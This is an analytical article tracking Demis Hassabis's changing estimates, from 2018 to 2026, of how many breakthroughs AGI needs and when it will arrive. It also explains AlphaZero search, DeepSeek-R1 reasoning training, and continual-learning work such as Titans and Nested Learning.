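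When Kantrowitz asked in January 2026 what was missing, Hassabis still named better memory and better long-term reasoning and planning, along with continual learning and more efficient use of context, according to CMSWire. He no longer listed language understanding, the most conspicuous gap he named in 2018.

### Was the estimate too high?

If AGI was six to twelve breakthroughs away in 2018 and one or two away in 2026, researchers must have made between four and eleven in the meantime. It is hard to name even four advances from those years as big as deep learning, so the 2018 number was probably too high. This is most likely because Hassabis expected different abilities to need different ideas, but scaling up one method produced several of those abilities.

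Other prominent researchers held similar views. In the same VentureBeat article, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that using vast amounts of computation did not really appeal to him and that researchers needed "better insights". Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told Ford that the path to AGI was very unclear. Hassabis's estimate has not been refuted, because no system has yet met his definition of AGI and nobody knows how many more ideas are needed to get there.

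At the end of 2018, Hassabis told VentureBeat that there was "still much further to go", but by May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, he thought human-level AI could be only a few years away (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*).

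## February 2024: large models necessary but probably not sufficient

In a podcast interview in February 2024, Dwarkesh Patel asked Hassabis whether a language model could have AlphaZero-style search on top of it. Hassabis called this "a super promising direction". He said better large models were "clearly a necessary, but probably insufficient component of an AGI system". Unlike in 2018, he did not say how many breakthroughs were missing, but he named planning as the part he most wanted to add.

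He seems to have meant "necessary" in a weaker sense than usual. He told Patel that a system could in theory build all its knowledge from scratch, and that some of his colleagues were working on this. But he thought the quickest and most plausible way to AGI was to start from what people had already put on the web. He said he would not be surprised to see "AGI-like systems within the next decade".

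### Scaling as an experiment

Patel asked what the strong scaling hypothesis gets right and wrong. He described it as the idea that enough compute, applied to a wide enough range of data, produces intelligence. Hassabis called this an empirical question. He said nobody knew whether scaling would hit "an asymptote or a brick wall", so developers should push it as hard as they could and find out. His "loose" bet was that AGI would need both scaling and invention, and he said DeepMind split its effort about evenly between them.

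Hassabis said that a tenfold increase in scale was probably the most a developer would want between one generation of models and the next. Settings that work for a small model can fail on a much larger one, so developers need results from sizes in between. He added that developers can often predict the training loss, but a lower loss does not always bring the expected gain in mathematics or on MMLU.

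The result may also be hard to interpret. If larger models stopped improving, that would count heavily against pure scaling, but steady improvement would leave open whether scaling is sufficient, because Hassabis expected larger models to keep improving and still lack something. In December 2025 he told Hannah Fry that his lab had "never really seen any wall", though returns might be diminishing, according to a transcript on Versolexis.

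Scaling had already surprised Hassabis. Models trained on text had acquired concepts that he once thought might need another algorithmic breakthrough, along with some grounding, a connection between words and the things they describe. He offered Patel two possible explanations for the grounding. The people who rate models' answers live in the physical world, so their feedback may carry some of it, and language may contain more of it than linguists had assumed.

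He made a similar admission about physics to Lex Fridman in 2025 (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). Five or ten years earlier, he would have said that a system probably had to act in the world to understand how objects behave. But Google's video generator Veo 3 seemed to have learned a good deal of this by watching videos. These cases are a reason to be cautious about his view that planning needs a separate mechanism.

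### How AlphaZero searches

The mechanism he had in mind came from AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and outputs a prior and a value. The prior is a probability for each move, which indicates the moves worth considering. The value estimates how the game will end.

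The program uses both to build a tree of possible continuations. It runs many simulations, each with three stages:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest score until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated.
2. **Expansion.** The network evaluates that position and supplies priors for the moves available there.
3. **Backup.** The program uses the new value to update the average for every move on the path.

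The score in the first stage balances how well a move has done so far against how little the program has explored it. *MiniZero* (2023) gives the rule as:

a* = argmaxₐ [ Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)) ]

Q(s, a) is the average value found so far after playing move a in position s. P(s, a) is the prior, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move. The sum counts the visits to all moves from that position. The constant c controls how much the program explores.

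Suppose the program has run 36 simulations from a position with three reasonable moves. Values range from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and c is 1.25.

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 29 | 0.55 | 0.175 | 0.725 |
| B | 0.25 | 6 | 0.52 | 0.268 | 0.788 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.188 | 0.588 |

B's bonus is 1.25 × 0.25 × 6/7, or 0.268. The program therefore tries B next, although A has the higher prior and average. If the network gives the new position a value of 0.80, B's average rises to (6 × 0.52 + 0.80)/7 = 0.56, which is above A's. The next simulation also goes to B, so search can override the network's initial ranking.

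In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move and chose a move with probability proportional to its visit count. The training algorithm then adjusted the network's priors toward the visit counts and its values toward the game results. Search therefore improved the network, which improved later searches.

Patel objected that running a large network at every point in a search tree takes immense compute. Hassabis replied that a better model needs less search. He estimated that a brute-force chess program such as Deep Blue or Stockfish examines millions of possibilities per move, AlphaGo and AlphaZero tens of thousands, and a human grandmaster a few hundred.

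These figures are rough. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. Their 100-game match allowed a minute per move, which comes to about 4.8 million positions per move for AlphaZero and 4.2 billion for Stockfish. The comparison still supports his point, because AlphaZero won 28 games and lost none while searching almost 900 times fewer positions.

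### Taking search beyond games

AlphaZero is given the rules of its game, so it can work out what position follows each move. Most real problems have no such rules. DeepMind's MuZero instead learns a model of what follows each action. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), which Hassabis co-authored, reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero at board games without being given the rules.

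Planning helped less on Atari games, where performance levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate. That explanation fits Hassabis's view that search depends on the quality of the model. MuZero also played well with a single simulation, which meant relying on the network's first choice. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that the network had absorbed the benefits of search during training. If so, a system may need less explicit search once it has learned from searching.

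Rewards are another difficulty. Patel asked how a system would tell whether a line of thought was good when, unlike in a game, there is no winner. Hassabis agreed that real-world goals can be much harder to specify, though he thought scientists could usually find a way. Later in the interview he said AI systems could search a huge space if someone gave them a clear objective, but had little idea how to ask the right question. Even a successful planning search would therefore fall short of his definition of AGI, which includes coming up with important conjectures.

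### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1, the first of what developers call reasoning models, in September 2024, seven months after the interview. These models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one.

DeepSeek started with a large pre-trained model and gave it problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. For each problem, the model wrote 16 attempts. A program rewarded those with the right answer in the right format, and the training algorithm compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

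Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and Aᵢ determines how much the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of that attempt. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and each earns 1 point, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Aᵢ is then +1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. The algorithm doesn't need to score the individual steps.

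DeepSeek first tried this without showing the model any human examples of reasoning. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches.

Like AlphaZero, DeepSeek's model learns from results and uses extra computation before giving an answer. But AlphaZero's search is a separate program that keeps a tree, counts visits and gets a value for each new position. DeepSeek's model produces one stream of text, and any backtracking happens within it.

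DeepSeek also tried AlphaZero-style tree search and could not get it to scale in training. Text offers far more possible continuations than chess, and limiting the branches could leave the search stuck on a mediocre solution. The team also struggled to train a model that could judge partial answers. They cautioned that their failure did not prove the approach unworkable. *DeepSearch* (2025) later built tree search into the training of a model with 1.5 billion parameters and reported the best mathematical results for that size, with 5.7 times fewer GPU hours.

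### Gemini Deep Think

Google DeepMind's best-known result with a reasoning model came at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). OpenAI's model solved the same five problems and got the same score (Willison, 2025).

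A year earlier, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had scored 28 points. Experts had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the systems took two to three days. Deep Think read the problems in ordinary language and wrote its proofs within the contest's limit of four and a half hours.

Luong and Lockhart credited new reinforcement learning techniques and "parallel thinking", in which the model explores several solutions at once and combines them. The team also gave the model a collection of good solutions and some general hints. Parallel thinking is closer to AlphaZero's search than a single chain of reasoning is. But Luong and Lockhart did not describe a search tree or a rule for dividing effort among branches, so their account does not establish that Google DeepMind had built the planner Hassabis proposed.

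In December 2025 Hassabis told Fry that models did not consistently make good use of their thinking time, such as by checking their answers with tools. "Maybe we're only 50% of the way there," he said in the Versolexis transcript. He compared the models of the time to AlphaGo, which started from human knowledge, and said that systems that discovered knowledge for themselves, as AlphaZero did, would come later. He also noted that the models still could not play a decent game of chess.

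He still included planning in the list of gaps he gave Big Technology a month later. In March 2026, he wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo's breakthrough continued to inform the lab's work towards AGI.

### Breakthrough or scaling?

Reasoning training makes Hassabis's forecast hard to score, because people can reasonably disagree about whether it was one of the missing breakthroughs.

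The best evidence that reasoning training was a breakthrough beyond scaling is a comparison of two DeepSeek models built from the same pre-trained network. On the 2024 AIME, V3, an ordinary model, scored 39.2%, and R1, a reasoning model, scored 79.8%. A larger network cannot explain the difference. Extra computation at answer time did little on its own when DeepSeek tested it on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which lacked this training. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Hassabis had also said in advance that large models lacked something of this kind.

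A believer in pure scaling can reply that developers had mainly found another way to use compute, because the method used old techniques and relied on scale. Reinforcement learning goes back decades, and by 2022 researchers were already training language models on their own successful chains of reasoning. DeepSeek saw no meaningful gains in its early experiments with smaller models, including one with 7 billion parameters, and succeeded after moving to models with 32 billion or more. Size was not the only factor, since a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics did improve later.

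The answer depends on which version of the scaling hypothesis is meant. Patel's version involved only compute and a wide range of data. Reasoning training added a reward for correct answers, so Hassabis was right to doubt that version. The pure scaling view also allows developers to improve and combine known methods, and reasoning training fits that view fairly well. Reasoning training also looks more like a major refinement than a "transformer-level" breakthrough, which is the standard that TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen* attributes to Hassabis.

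If reasoning models were a breakthrough, Hassabis's February 2024 doubts about large models proved correct within months. AGI would then have needed two or three breakthroughs from that date, since he still expected one or two more after reasoning models appeared. Because they arrived so quickly, they would also suggest that needing another breakthrough might not delay AGI for long.

If it was scaling, then planning is another ability, like concepts and intuitive physics, that known methods at least partly supplied after Hassabis had expected to need something more. That would make it more likely that known methods will also supply the remaining items on his list. Much depends on the half of "thinking" that he considered unsolved. If more reinforcement learning makes reasoning reliable, the case for pure scaling gets stronger, but if developers need a new kind of planner, Hassabis will have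 been right about the gap he identified in 2024.

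## December 2025 to October 2026: "one or two more" breakthroughs and shorter forecasts

In February 2024, Hassabis did not say how many breakthroughs AGI still needed, but that December he told the news site Axios that the industry would probably need a couple more big ones (*Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030*, 2025). He kept to about that number until at least January 2026, though his forecasts of when AGI would arrive varied much more.

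### Where "one or two" comes from

The words "one or two" go back at least to 20 May 2025, when Kantrowitz interviewed Hassabis and Google co-founder Sergey Brin on stage at I/O, Google's developer conference. Kantrowitz asked how much improvement was left in the best models. Hassabis said existing techniques were still bringing incredible gains, but getting all the way to AGI "may require one or two more new breakthroughs". The wording is the same in Kantrowitz's *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics* (2025) and The Singju Post's transcript.

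Axios covered the same conversation and reported that Hassabis thought the industry would "probably" need a couple more breakthroughs, though he had said "may". The December 2024 remark is known only from a paraphrase in that article, so it may also have been more tentative than it looks.

Google had announced Deep Think that day, and Kantrowitz asked whether it was one of the advances Hassabis had in mind. "It's maybe part of one, shall we say?" he answered. He said better reasoning would require other advances too, and that no system could yet propose a conjecture or a new theory in physics. On this account, one breakthrough could be several advances that together supply an ability. That makes the number harder to check, because nobody can say when enough of those advances have been made to count as a breakthrough.

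In the other 2025 interviews he did not always give a number. When Kantrowitz asked him in January what AGI would take, he listed missing abilities instead of a number (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*). In July he again named a missing ability, telling Fridman that a true AGI system would need a model of how the world works.

Hassabis returned to the number in September, at a conference run by the All-In podcast. The host David Friedberg asked him what was missing, and whether he disagreed with rival lab heads who thought AGI was a few years away. Hassabis said "maybe scaling will get us there", but if he had to bet, he thought "one or two missing breakthroughs" were probably still required and would come over the next five or so years, according to The Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025). He put AGI five to ten years away. This statement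 is more useful than most of the others because he dated the breakthroughs as well as AGI.

### The Axios summit

Hassabis gave the fullest version of the claim on 4 December 2025, in a San Francisco interview with the Axios co-founder Mike Allen, which Axios quotes in *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks*. He guessed that AGI would take one or two more big breakthroughs, by which he meant "a Transformer level or AlphaGo level type of breakthrough". He was not counting the innovation he said was going on all the time, including in how labs scale existing techniques. He suspected that once AGI existed, people would look back and find that "one or two of those things were still required, in addition to scaling".

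Of his two examples, the transformer was a new neural network design that other developers then spent years scaling, while AlphaGo was a new combination of mostly existing methods. If a combination like that counts as a breakthrough, Hassabis is closer to the pure scaling view than he sounds, because that view also allows for combining known methods. If only something like the transformer counts, he does disagree with that view. He has not said which example is closer to what he means.

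At the same event he made his strongest statement in favour of scaling. Developers "must push that to the maximum", he said, because scaled-up systems would at minimum be a key component of AGI. He added, "It could be the entirety of the AGI system." Business Insider published the quotation the following week in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis says AI scaling 'must be pushed'*. It is compatible with what Axios quoted, since he thought scaling might be enough but guessed that it would not be.

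### How the press reported it

In its own summary, Business Insider went further, reporting that Hassabis said "scaling alone will likely get the industry to AGI" but suspected one or two other breakthroughs would be needed. These two claims contradict each other. The first also conflicts with Axios's account, in which Hassabis said that systems like Gemini had to be scaled up at a minimum and that even this might not be enough.

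Axios's version is more reliable because it is based on Hassabis's own words, while Business Insider quoted nothing to support "likely". The reporter probably read "could be the entirety" as a forecast. The mistake matters because the article was about who believes in scaling, and it contrasted Hassabis with Yann LeCun, who doubts it. Someone who took only the first half of the sentence would misunderstand Hassabis's position on scaling.

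Summaries have also erred in the other direction. After Hassabis's Davos interview in January 2026, the podcast-summary site Stellar Moments wrote that he "thinks we need one or two more genuine breakthroughs". He had told Kantrowitz that he was "definitely a subscriber to the idea that maybe we need" them, which commits him only to taking the idea seriously.

### Davos

The Davos interview adds to the Axios version by linking the breakthroughs to specific missing abilities. Hassabis listed four, from continual learning to long-term planning, and said the breakthroughs would be "along the lines of" these. Since he expected only one or two breakthroughs, he must have thought a single idea would supply several of the abilities, whereas in 2018 he had seemed to expect roughly one idea per ability.

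The other is an openness to hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with other techniques. Hassabis gave AlphaGo and AlphaFold as examples, along with AlphaEvolve, in which Google DeepMind paired language models with a search method modelled on evolution. He thought discovering new knowledge might require something beyond existing methods. A breakthrough of this type would add to a large model rather than replace it.

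### The number drops out

After Davos, Hassabis's public statements became less specific about what was missing. In January he had leaned towards thinking a breakthrough was needed. In a 20VC interview released on 7 April 2026, he told Stebbings that "there might be a 50/50 chance there's some things missing" that would take breakthroughs, according to Versolexis. He did not say how many breakthroughs might be needed, but said he would back his own lab to make them "if there are any".

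The difference may not mean much, because Versolexis's transcript is unofficial and people often say "50/50" when they mean that they don't know. In the same conversation, Hassabis said that "quite a few things" were missing and that it was getting harder to get the same gains from the same ideas. He expected labs that could invent new algorithms to pull ahead over the next few years. That expectation is hard to reconcile with the idea that there may be nothing left to invent, unless he meant that new ideas would bring AGI sooner without being necessary for it.

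Hassabis recorded the Stanford interview in May, the same week as that year's I/O, and McDowell published it in June. In it, he did not say how many breakthroughs AGI still needed. He said the leading labs could see "what extra things are needed" and were working on them, and that a lot of work remained. But he explained his growing confidence by pointing to progress that had already happened. Agents and tool use had become useful in people's work, and several things he had thought "were maybe a bit further out" were happening now.

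He told Axios much the same that week. Axios' *DeepMind CEO: AI agents are a "practice run" for AGI* (2026) reported that his forecast reflected growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. That confidence is compatible with expecting a breakthrough along the way, but the emphasis differs from his remark at Davos that AI systems at the time were "nowhere near" the creativity AGI would need.

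In July he posted an essay on X calling for urgent action on AI's risks. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* quotes him as writing that AGI "is probably only a few short years away". The quoted passages are about preparing for AGI and don't mention missing breakthroughs.

Then in October he told Ben Cohen of the Wall Street Journal that AGI could be two to three years away. "It's soon," he said. Four accounts of the interview include this forecast but not the number of breakthroughs needed: the Shanghai outlet The Paper's (澎湃新闻) *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), Ukraine's InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026), 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026), and Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

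Hassabis hasn't said that the one or two breakthroughs have happened, or that he was wrong to expect them. Some interviewers didn't ask about this. At Stanford, for example, the questions were about his career, science, regulation and jobs. But his last clear statement that a breakthrough was more likely than not to be needed was in January 2026, when he also thought AGI was five to ten years away.

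### The forecasts

Hassabis was giving dates for AGI before he began counting the breakthroughs it needs. He told Stebbings that when he and Shane Legg started DeepMind in 2010, they extrapolated progress in computing power and algorithms and predicted that AGI would take around 20 years. In May 2023, he forecast AGI in "just a few years" and added "maybe within a decade", according to Fortune (2023).

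| When he said it | Forecast | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | About 20 years | Around 2030 |
| May 2023 | A few years, maybe within a decade | By 2033 |
| February 2024 | Would not be surprised by "AGI-like systems" within a decade | By 2034 |
| January 2025 | Three to five years | Early 2028 to early 2030 |
| May 2025 | Five to ten years; if pressed, just after 2030 | 2030 to 2035 |
| September 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
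| December 2025 | Five to ten years | Late 2030 to late 2035 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 |
| April 2026 | "A very good chance" within five years | By 2031 |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| July 2026 | "A few short years" | No date |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

In the May 2026 entry, Stanford's machine-generated transcript quotes Hassabis as saying that AGI is a few years away, "maybe like 20, 30 plus or minus a year". He clearly said "2030", because 20 or 30 years would contradict "a few years away", and he told Axios the same week that he expected AGI around 2030 and now saw 2029 as possible. The Paper reported the Stanford forecast as three to five years, plus or minus one year. This counts the margin twice, because 2030 plus or minus a year is already about three to five years from mid-2026.

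Hassabis's forecasts lengthened before they shortened. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz that AGI was three to five years away, which implied 2028–2030. Four months later he told Kantrowitz five to ten years, and he was still giving that range in January 2026, when it implied 2031–2036. In October 2026 his forecast was two to three years. The midpoint of that range is April 2029, only three months later than the midpoint of his January 2025 range.

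Hassabis's view also changed more between January and May than it did in October. The middle of his range moved from about mid-2033 to 2030 between January and May, and he brought it forward by roughly one more year in the October interview. Press reports compared October's "two to three years" with the "three to five" he had given earlier in 2026, a modest change. These midpoints are crude, since "five to ten years" is a round figure, but the January-to-May change is too big to be explained by rounding.

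### Has his view really not changed?

In April, Stebbings asked whether AGI was closer than Hassabis had thought, and whether his view had changed over time. "Not really," he replied. He described the forecast from 2010 and said that "we're pretty much on track".

This claim holds up fairly well over the sixteen years. Hassabis still expected AGI around 2030, while many forecasters had moved their own dates by decades. His account of 2010 is a recollection, although he pointed out that Legg's blog posts from that period can still be checked online.

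His claim that nothing had changed doesn't hold up for the preceding months. In January he had said AGI was five to ten years away, and in April he saw a very good chance of it within five. Those statements are consistent only if he already thought the early end of the range was very likely, in which case "five to ten" was misleading. By October he had stopped saying that nothing had changed, and told the Journal that his timelines were getting closer.

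There is little sign that Hassabis's forecast shortened because he adopted an easier definition of AGI. His July essay still used his usual definition. According to InternetUA, the Einstein Test he described to the Journal had a cutoff of 1901 and Einstein's 1905 papers as its target, instead of 1911 and general relativity, but he had already used 1901 at the All-In conference in 2025. The one requirement he may have dropped is physical intelligence. He included it at Davos, when his forecast was longer, and the reports of the October interview don't mention it. Leaving out robotics could plausibly account for a few years' difference.

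The setting may also have affected his answers, since speakers tend to mention the far end of a range when they want to calm people down and the near end when they want people to prepare. Hassabis gave some of his longest forecasts while arguing against hype, when interviewers put rivals' bolder claims to him. At All-In, he called it "nonsense" to describe current models as having PhD-level intelligence. By May 2026, he told Axios that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" terms, such as "the foothills of the singularity", because he wanted governments and economists to take AGI seriously. He was talking about his vocabulary, and he gave no hint that he had shortened a forecast for effect.

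Hassabis also seldom attaches a probability to a range. "Five to ten years" could mean that he is nearly certain AGI will arrive in that period or that he thinks it slightly more likely than not. He told Stebbings that he had "a probability distribution around the timings", which he has not published. Much of the apparent movement in his forecasts might come from his describing different parts of that distribution.

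### What a shorter forecast implies about breakthroughs

If AGI still needs one or two breakthroughs, an earlier date means expecting them sooner. A simple model can illustrate how much sooner, though the numbers below are not estimates. In the model, breakthroughs of the right kind arrive at random, once every three years on average, and each is useful immediately.

With t as the number of years available, the chances are:

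P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−t/3)

P(at least two) = 1 − e^(−t/3) × (1 + t/3)

| Years available | At least one breakthrough | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 57% | 20% |
| 5 | 81% | 50% |
| 7.5 | 92% | 71% |

The rate of one breakthrough every three years falls within the range Hassabis implied at All-In, where he expected one or two breakthroughs in about five years, or one every two and a half to five years. The 7.5-year row is the midpoint of his December 2025 forecast, and the 2.5-year row is the midpoint of his October 2026 forecast.

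The longer forecast leaves reasonable time for two more breakthroughs, but on the shorter one, needing two gives AGI only a one-in-five chance of arriving on time. If only one is missing, the chance is still just slightly better than even. So if both of Hassabis's forecasts are reasonable, something else must have changed between them. Discovery could have become faster, fewer breakthroughs could be missing than he thought, or researchers could already have made some of them.

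**Faster discovery.** To get the 7.5-year odds in 2.5 years, breakthroughs would have to arrive three times as fast, or once a year. In May 2026 Hassabis gave one reason the pace might rise. He said the leading labs were all quite focused on systems that speed up their own development, and that coding agents were already making engineers much more productive, which he called "soft self-improvement". He did not think systems were yet improving on their own. Faster coding won't triple the rate of breakthroughs if coding isn't what limits researchers. Hassabis told Stebbings that computing power was the big bottleneck, partly because researchers have to test a new idea at a reasonable scale before they can trust it in the main system. If AI agents proposed more ideas, more of them would have to wait for testing.

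In 2018, Hassabis estimated that AGI needed six to twelve breakthroughs. If he already expected AGI around 2030, he was also assuming a fast pace then, with one breakthrough every one to two years, although his 2018 number was probably too high.

**Fewer breakthroughs may be missing.** His "50/50" remark from April makes a large difference here. If AGI certainly needs either one or two breakthroughs, with equal odds, the chance of having them all within 2.5 years is 38%, the average of 57% for one and 20% for two. If there is instead a 50% chance that nothing is missing, and otherwise the same equal odds of one or two, the chance rises to 69%. Over 7.5 years, with one or two certainly missing, it was 82%. A modest change of mind about whether a breakthrough is needed could therefore explain most of the shorter forecast, with no change in the speed of research. His forecast would then depend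 much more than before on scaling being enough.

**Pieces already found.** Researchers may have a decisive idea for some time before anyone knows how much it can do, as they did with the transformer. In May 2025 Hassabis said that Google DeepMind had "lots of promising ideas" in development and hoped to bring them into Gemini. His remark at Stanford about things arriving earlier than expected fits this explanation best. It would also account for his silence about numbers, since a lab chief has little reason to announce that his researchers have found the missing piece. But this is speculation, and the other two explanations could also account for his silence.

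The reports of the October interview don't settle why he was confident. 24matins attributed his confidence partly to progress in autonomous agents, drawing on his remarks in May. The Paper pointed to Isomorphic Labs, which had raised $2.1 billion that spring and hoped to begin its first human trials, but success in drug discovery would be little evidence of progress in continual learning or invention. Neither outlet quoted him giving his reasons.

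In the model, a breakthrough is useful on the day it happens, which is optimistic. GPT-3 came nearly three years after the transformer was published. If the last missing idea took that long to develop, researchers would need to have it by about November 2026 to reach AGI by October 2029, the later end of Hassabis's forecast. Reasoning models developed faster, reaching a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad ten months after o1's release. At that pace, researchers could find the idea as late as the end of 2028 and still reach AGI by October 2029.

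## What he says is missing: continual learning, memory, planning, world models and invention

In April 2026 Hassabis told the start-up investor Y Combinator that continual learning, long-term reasoning, consistency and some aspects of memory were all unsolved, and that he thought AGI would require all of them. He put the odds that one or two big ideas were still missing at "about 50-50". He had given Stebbings the same odds earlier that month, so he probably meant them as an estimate, not as another way of saying he didn't know.

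In other interviews, he says AI also lacks the ability to invent and a world model good enough to plan with. It is easier to judge how likely he is to be right one ability at a time, because making models larger improves some of these abilities much more than others.

### Why a trained model stops learning

Language models lack continual learning because their developers stop adjusting the parameters before release. If a user tells a model a new fact, the model can use it only while it stays in the context window, which is the text the model can process at once.

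Developers have several reasons to freeze a model. The best known is catastrophic forgetting, which elastic weight consolidation reduced only in small experiments. Another is compute, since a model would need roughly three times as much to learn from everything it read as to only read it. Millions of people also share the same parameters, so a falsehood that one user taught the model could appear in another user's answers. And if the parameters kept changing, the developer's pre-release safety tests would have been run on a model that no longer existed.

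Developers have mostly worked around the problem by making context windows longer. Hassabis told Y Combinator that this was "pretty brute force", because the system stores everything, including things that are unimportant or wrong. People hold only about seven digits in working memory, while a model can hold a million tokens or more. But he said a million tokens covers only about 20 minutes of live video recorded in full. At that rate, a month of 16-hour days would take about 1.4 billion tokens. Standard attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the month would need about two million times as many comparisons as the 20 minutes. Hassabis said that even with perfect storage, finding the memory relevant to a particular decision takes work.

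In January 2026 Google released Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on a user's own data. Hassabis called it "the first baby steps" in an interview with Kantrowitz, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (2026). He wanted to go deeper than putting the data in the context window, with a technique that changes the model itself over time, but said nobody had found one yet. He thought the best work on it was DeepMind's own AlphaZero family of systems, which kept learning on top of what they already knew. But they learned in games, and he did not know whether their methods would carry over to the real world.

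### Titans: a memory that changes while the model reads

Attention keeps every token in the window and compares them all, which is accurate but takes a lot of computation. Recurrent networks, an older design, compress everything they have read into a memory of fixed size, which takes less computation but loses detail. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), a Google Research paper, combines the two approaches. It uses attention for recent text and a second neural network as a long-term memory. The second network's parameters change while the model reads.

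For each token x, the model computes a key k and a value v, which are roughly a label and the content to file under it. The memory M should return the value when it receives the key, so its loss is the squared error:

ℓ(M; x) = ‖M(k) − v‖²

After each token, the memory updates itself in two steps:

S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t

- ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and size of the change that the new token calls for. Behrouz and colleagues call it surprise, because it is large when the memory's prediction is badly wrong.
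- θ_t sets how strongly the new surprise changes the memory.
- η_t sets how much of the earlier surprise, S_{t−1}, carries over. People tend to remember what happened just after a shock as well as the shock itself, and this term has a similar effect.
- α_t is a forgetting rate, which makes room by fading what the memory already holds.

Suppose the memory is a single number m, which starts at 0 and should return 1 for a key of 1. The loss is (m − 1)², and its gradient is 2(m − 1), which is −2 at first. With θ = 0.25, η = 0.5 and no forgetting, S is 0.5, so m rises to 0.5. If the same item appears again, the gradient is only −1, because m is already halfway to 1. The new surprise adds 0.25 and half of the earlier surprise adds another 0.25, so m reaches 1.

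This is ordinary gradient descent with momentum and weight decay, which developers have long used to train networks. The new part is when it happens and what controls it. During normal training, the model learns to set θ, η and α for each token. For example, it can then bring η close to zero when the subject changes, so that an old surprise doesn't affect unrelated text.

Titans beat transformers with the same context window and was competitive with transformers that could attend to the entire text. Behrouz and colleagues also ran "needle in a haystack" tests, in which a model must find a fact hidden in a long text. Titans could handle more than two million tokens and was more accurate than the designs they compared it with. But their largest language models had 760 million parameters, about a hundredth of Chinchilla's size, and many designs that work well at that size have not replaced the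 transformer at larger ones.

*Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, tested the Titans design on language, product recommendation and forecasting. It confirmed that the memory recovers information a model loses when it reads a text in separate chunks. But when the rest of the network stayed frozen, updating the memory was not enough for meaningful learning after training. Titans is therefore better evidence on memory than on continual learning. It helps a model keep track of a very long text, which is different from learning a new subject and still knowing it months later.

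### Attempts at lasting learning

Google researchers addressed the harder problem in *Nested Learning* (2025). In Titans, the memory changes with every token and everything else stays fixed. *Nested Learning* instead proposes a "continuum memory system", a series of network blocks that update at different rates, so that new information can be stored first in the fast blocks while the slow ones preserve older knowledge. This resembles the theory that the hippocampus learns quickly and the neocortex slowly. The researchers combined the system with a version of Titans that learns to modify its own update rule, and called the result Hope. They reported that Hope was better at continual learning and at reasoning over long texts than the designs they compared it with.

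*Nested Learning* also attributes forgetting to a network's limited capacity. The network has to compress what it learns, which means discarding something to take in something new. If that is right, no algorithm will eliminate forgetting, but a good one would select what to discard. That is close to what Hassabis asked for at Davos when he said that systems should store only the important things.

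Results from 2026 are limited. Google Research proposed a "sleep" phase for language models in October, which shows that the company was still looking for a method. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) adopts the idea of fast and slow memories but places them outside the model, as stores of earlier prompts and answers. The system could reuse a stored answer for 47.7% of 310 test prompts, which saves computation, but the model itself does not learn.

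Outside Google, the reinforcement-learning pioneer Rich Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. The algorithm keeps resetting a small share of a neural network's least useful units, so the network always has fresh ones to learn with. Sutton and Javed aim to build a trillion-parameter system that learns constantly and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Nobody has yet shown continual backprop working on a leading language model.

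### Genie 3 and SIMA 2

A world model is a learned model of how an environment behaves and responds to actions. Hassabis considers one essential for long-term planning, since a system has to predict the results of its actions before it can choose between them. He told Kantrowitz that people do this without effort, as when someone spends four years on a degree to get a better job in ten years' time. He said AI systems could not yet plan on that scale.

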